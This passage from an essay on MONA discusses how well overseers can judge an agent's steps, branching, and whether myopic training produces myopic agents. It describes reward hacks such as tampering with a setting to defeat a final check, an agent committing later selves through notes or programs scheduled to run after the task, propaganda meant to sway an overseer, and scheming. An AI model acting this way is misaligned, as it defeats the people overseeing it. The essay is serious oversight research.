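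Smaller steps aren't always easier to evaluate. Byrnes imagines an AI designing an aircraft that proposes to email a bolt supplier and ask what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. To judge whether this one short email is worth sending, an auditor might need to know the whole design so far and a good deal of aerospace engineering and metallurgy. The auditor would also have to pick it over thousands of similar proposals that wouldn't help the project. Byrnes suspects that this could take almost as much work as redoing the project up to that point.

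Rohin Shah's version of MONA reduces this problem somewhat by letting the overseer see the history of the attempt and, for an agent that uses a computer, the immediate result of each action. But the history grows with every step, so a two-line action late in a long task could take longer to evaluate than a page of text at the beginning. Some tasks may have no step size that is both small enough to be safe and large enough to make sense to the overseer.

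### Branching at responses from outside

Farquhar and colleagues also make an argument that doesn't depend on the designer's choice of step size. They hypothesize that branching makes several steps harder to evaluate than one step of similar length. Branching occurs because the agent can choose each action based on the latest response from outside.

Suppose a plan contains ten commands, each of which could return one of three results, and the agent would react differently to each result. An overseer who had to approve the whole plan in advance would face 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sequences of results. If the agent instead wrote one response of the same length with no conditional instructions, the overseer would read a single text. The environment determines where the results arrive, whatever step size the designer uses for training.

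The argument is weaker for an overseer who reads the transcript afterwards. Only one of the 59,049 sequences has happened by then, and the results may make the agent's actions easier to understand. The risks of tampering and of unfamiliar situations remain, but neither requires much branching. In case 3, the changed setting undermines the final check even if every tool returns what the agent expected.

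The MONA paper doesn't test the hypothesis, because its experiments compare training methods and don't measure how well overseers judge the same plan with and without outside responses. A direct test could give reviewers pairs of equally long plans that contain the same cheat, where only one plan in each pair requires waiting for outside responses. If the hypothesis is right, reviewers should miss the cheat more often in that plan. Testing reviewers before and after the agent carries out the plan would show whether the difficulty comes from the number of possible paths.

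*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) provides some indirect theoretical evidence from a related question. It compares process supervision, where a learner receives a verdict on each step, with outcome supervision, where the learner receives a verdict only on the final result and has to work out which of the n steps went wrong. The paper derives an advantage for process supervision that grows in proportion to n/log n. It calculates that process supervision needs about 6.7 times fewer examples for a chain of 20 steps and 21.7 times fewer for 100 steps.

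*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from process, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps. This looks like the opposite of the earlier result, but the two are compatible because n/log n is well within a polynomial factor.

Together, they suggest that judging a sequence by its result gets harder as the sequence grows, though not necessarily as fast as the 59,049 paths would imply. They don't isolate the effect of outside responses, because a chain of pure reasoning also has steps in this sense. Jia and colleagues' theorem also assumes that the training data adequately cover the situations in which the learner might end up, which is least likely to be true of the unfamiliar situations that worry Farquhar and colleagues.

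There is also more than one way to draw a boundary that doesn't depend on the designer. Byrnes examines a version of the idea from Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, in which training never carries credit back across a real-world action. A model could think unobserved for five hours and then propose an email, and all of this would be one step as long as the model had no contact with people or the live internet during those hours. It could still consult a saved copy of the internet.

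Under the MONA paper's footnote, each saved page the model reads would end a step, because the model can react to it. Karnofsky would count the reading as part of the same step, because it changes nothing outside the model's sealed environment. His boundary suits concerns about tampering, since an agent can't tamper with the world by reading saved pages, while the footnote's suits concerns about branching. Both boundaries depend on facts about the environment, but they can divide the same five hours into one step or several hundred.

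### Every step is the outcome of smaller ones

Some critics doubt that supervising an agent's steps differs in kind from supervising its results. Stuhlmüller and Byun's essay for Ought, *The spectrum* (2022), places systems on a scale between the two. At one end, people break a task into parts they understand and supervise the reasoning directly. At the other, training optimizes the whole system for its final results. Stuhlmüller and Byun think most systems will end up in between.

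Stuhlmüller and Byun give the example of a system that answers questions by writing search queries, extracting passages from the results and summarising them. If each part learns from human examples, the system is process-based. If the query-writing part instead learns to write whichever queries lead to highly rated answers, the system becomes more outcome-based, though it still has the same parts. They add that neural networks are always outcome-based to some extent, because training adjusts every layer according to how well the whole network performs.

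Byrnes makes the same point by looking inside a single step. He describes an AI that has to find a cheaper lidar, a laser sensor for cars. It thinks for a while, prints a first step, then thinks again and prints another. Each printout is the outcome of hidden thinking, even though together they look like a process people can follow, so Byrnes calls the term "process-based" "almost a shell game". MONA's reward for a step is likewise an outcome reward for everything the model did within that step.

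*The Critical Horizon* (2026) expresses this scale as a number, k, the interval between verdicts on individual steps. In an attempt with 64 steps, k = 1 gives 63 verdicts (by convention the starting step has none), k = 8 gives seven, and k = 64 gives none, leaving only the final outcome. A designer can choose any value in between, and the mathematics marks no point where process supervision becomes outcome supervision.

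Shah answers that MONA combines two largely independent choices. Designers choose what kind of feedback to give and whether training passes rewards back to earlier steps. In their main experiments, Farquhar and colleagues varied only how far back training passed rewards. Ought's scale concerns the kind of feedback, while the line between single-step and multi-step hacks concerns where training stops passing rewards back. At any given boundary, training either passes a reward back or doesn't. This is a good answer as long as the overseer's approval doesn't depend on observed outcomes.

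### Long-sighted agents from short-sighted training

Cutting off credit may not change how an agent thinks. Farquhar and colleagues cite Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who argued in 2020 that myopic training need not produce a myopic agent. If an overseer approves actions according to their long-term value, an agent that plans far ahead will be good at predicting which actions the overseer will approve. Training can therefore favour long-term planning even though it never credits an action for later rewards.

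Ngo also pointed out that for every approval function there is an ordinary reward function with the same best behaviour. If M(s, a) is the approval for action a in state s, that reward function is:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ · max over a′ of M(s′, a′)

Suppose that in case 3 the overseer gives 0.8 to an honest first turn and 0.3 to changing the setting, and that the best action in the next turn would get 0.5 either way. With γ = 1, the equivalent rewards are 0.3 and −0.2. An agent that maximizes the whole return adds the 0.5 still to come, which restores 0.8 and 0.3, so it ranks the two actions as the myopic agent does. The same behaviour can therefore be best under one-step training and under ordinary RL with different rewards. Calling a hack multi-step under the credit criterion describes how a particular training setup would reinforce it, and we may learn little from it about how far ahead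 the agent was planning.

In a reply at the time, Shah agreed that myopic training probably doesn't lead to myopic thinking. He thought its main benefit was that a small error in approval is unlikely to make a catastrophic strategy optimal, while a small error in a reward function can. The overseer would have to approve of the strategy's actions as they happened. A person watching the boat that circled to collect power-ups would not have approved of the circling.

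Ngo was not persuaded. He argued that to train a very capable agent, overseers would have to predict the consequences of its actions, and that their predictions could lead them to approve of the same bad plans. He imagined an AI that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with propaganda. An overseer who works out the rest of the book to judge the opening paragraph might be swayed by the propaganda before the AI has written it. Limiting the step to one paragraph would not help, because the overseer can't judge the paragraph without predicting the rest of the book. Ngo and Shah came to agree that their main disagreement was whether people can judge actions other than by estimating their consequences.

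*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) describes a small experiment that tests whether an agent trained with a discount factor of 0, which counts only the current reward, still learns to act for later reward. At each step, the agent either cooperates with its future self or defects. Defecting raises the current reward and lowers the next one, so the agent should always defect, but with some learning algorithms it learned to cooperate.

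Selection among agents can have this effect even if no agent plans ahead. Suppose defecting adds 1 to the current reward and takes 2 from the next. If a developer trains several copies myopically and keeps those with the highest total reward, the copies that happen to cooperate will survive, even though no update assigned credit across steps. In the same way, a developer who used MONA but chose among the finished models by their returns could bring back some of the pressure towards multi-step hacks.

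An agent could also use one action to commit itself to a later course. In its first turn, it might leave instructions in a notes file that it reads in every later turn, or schedule a program to run after the task ends. MONA would not reward the action for what follows. But if the agent already wanted the later result, it could work out the commitment in its private reasoning and make it in a single step. By the dependence criterion, the hack could be multi-step even though the agent did all its planning in one turn.

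Byrnes thinks agents trained this way will probably have some longer-term goals. An agent has to form expectations about the future to predict what an overseer will approve, because the overseer cares about the future. Goals based on those expectations will usually lead to well-rated actions, so training will tend to reinforce them. Training would discourage the agent from giving up approval now for a later gain, but a capable agent might do something irreversible the first time it did so. Joe Carlsmith similarly argues in *Scheming AIs* that short episodes meant to produce long-term optimization can make goals that extend beyond the episode more likely. MONA's approval has much the same purpose.

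Farquhar and colleagues accept that an agent might commit its later selves in this way, since MONA removes only the incentive that comes from RL. They don't think such commitments are inevitable, and they expect RL to offer finer control over how an agent relates to its future selves than anyone has over how people relate to theirs. Despite his objections, Byrnes agrees that cutting off credit at real-world actions solves a narrower problem, in which training rewards small, unnoticed acts of power-seeking until they grow into large ones. Shortening the steps adds little protection against a deliberate commitment, because writing a note takes only one step. The overseer still has to recognise what the note is for when it appears.
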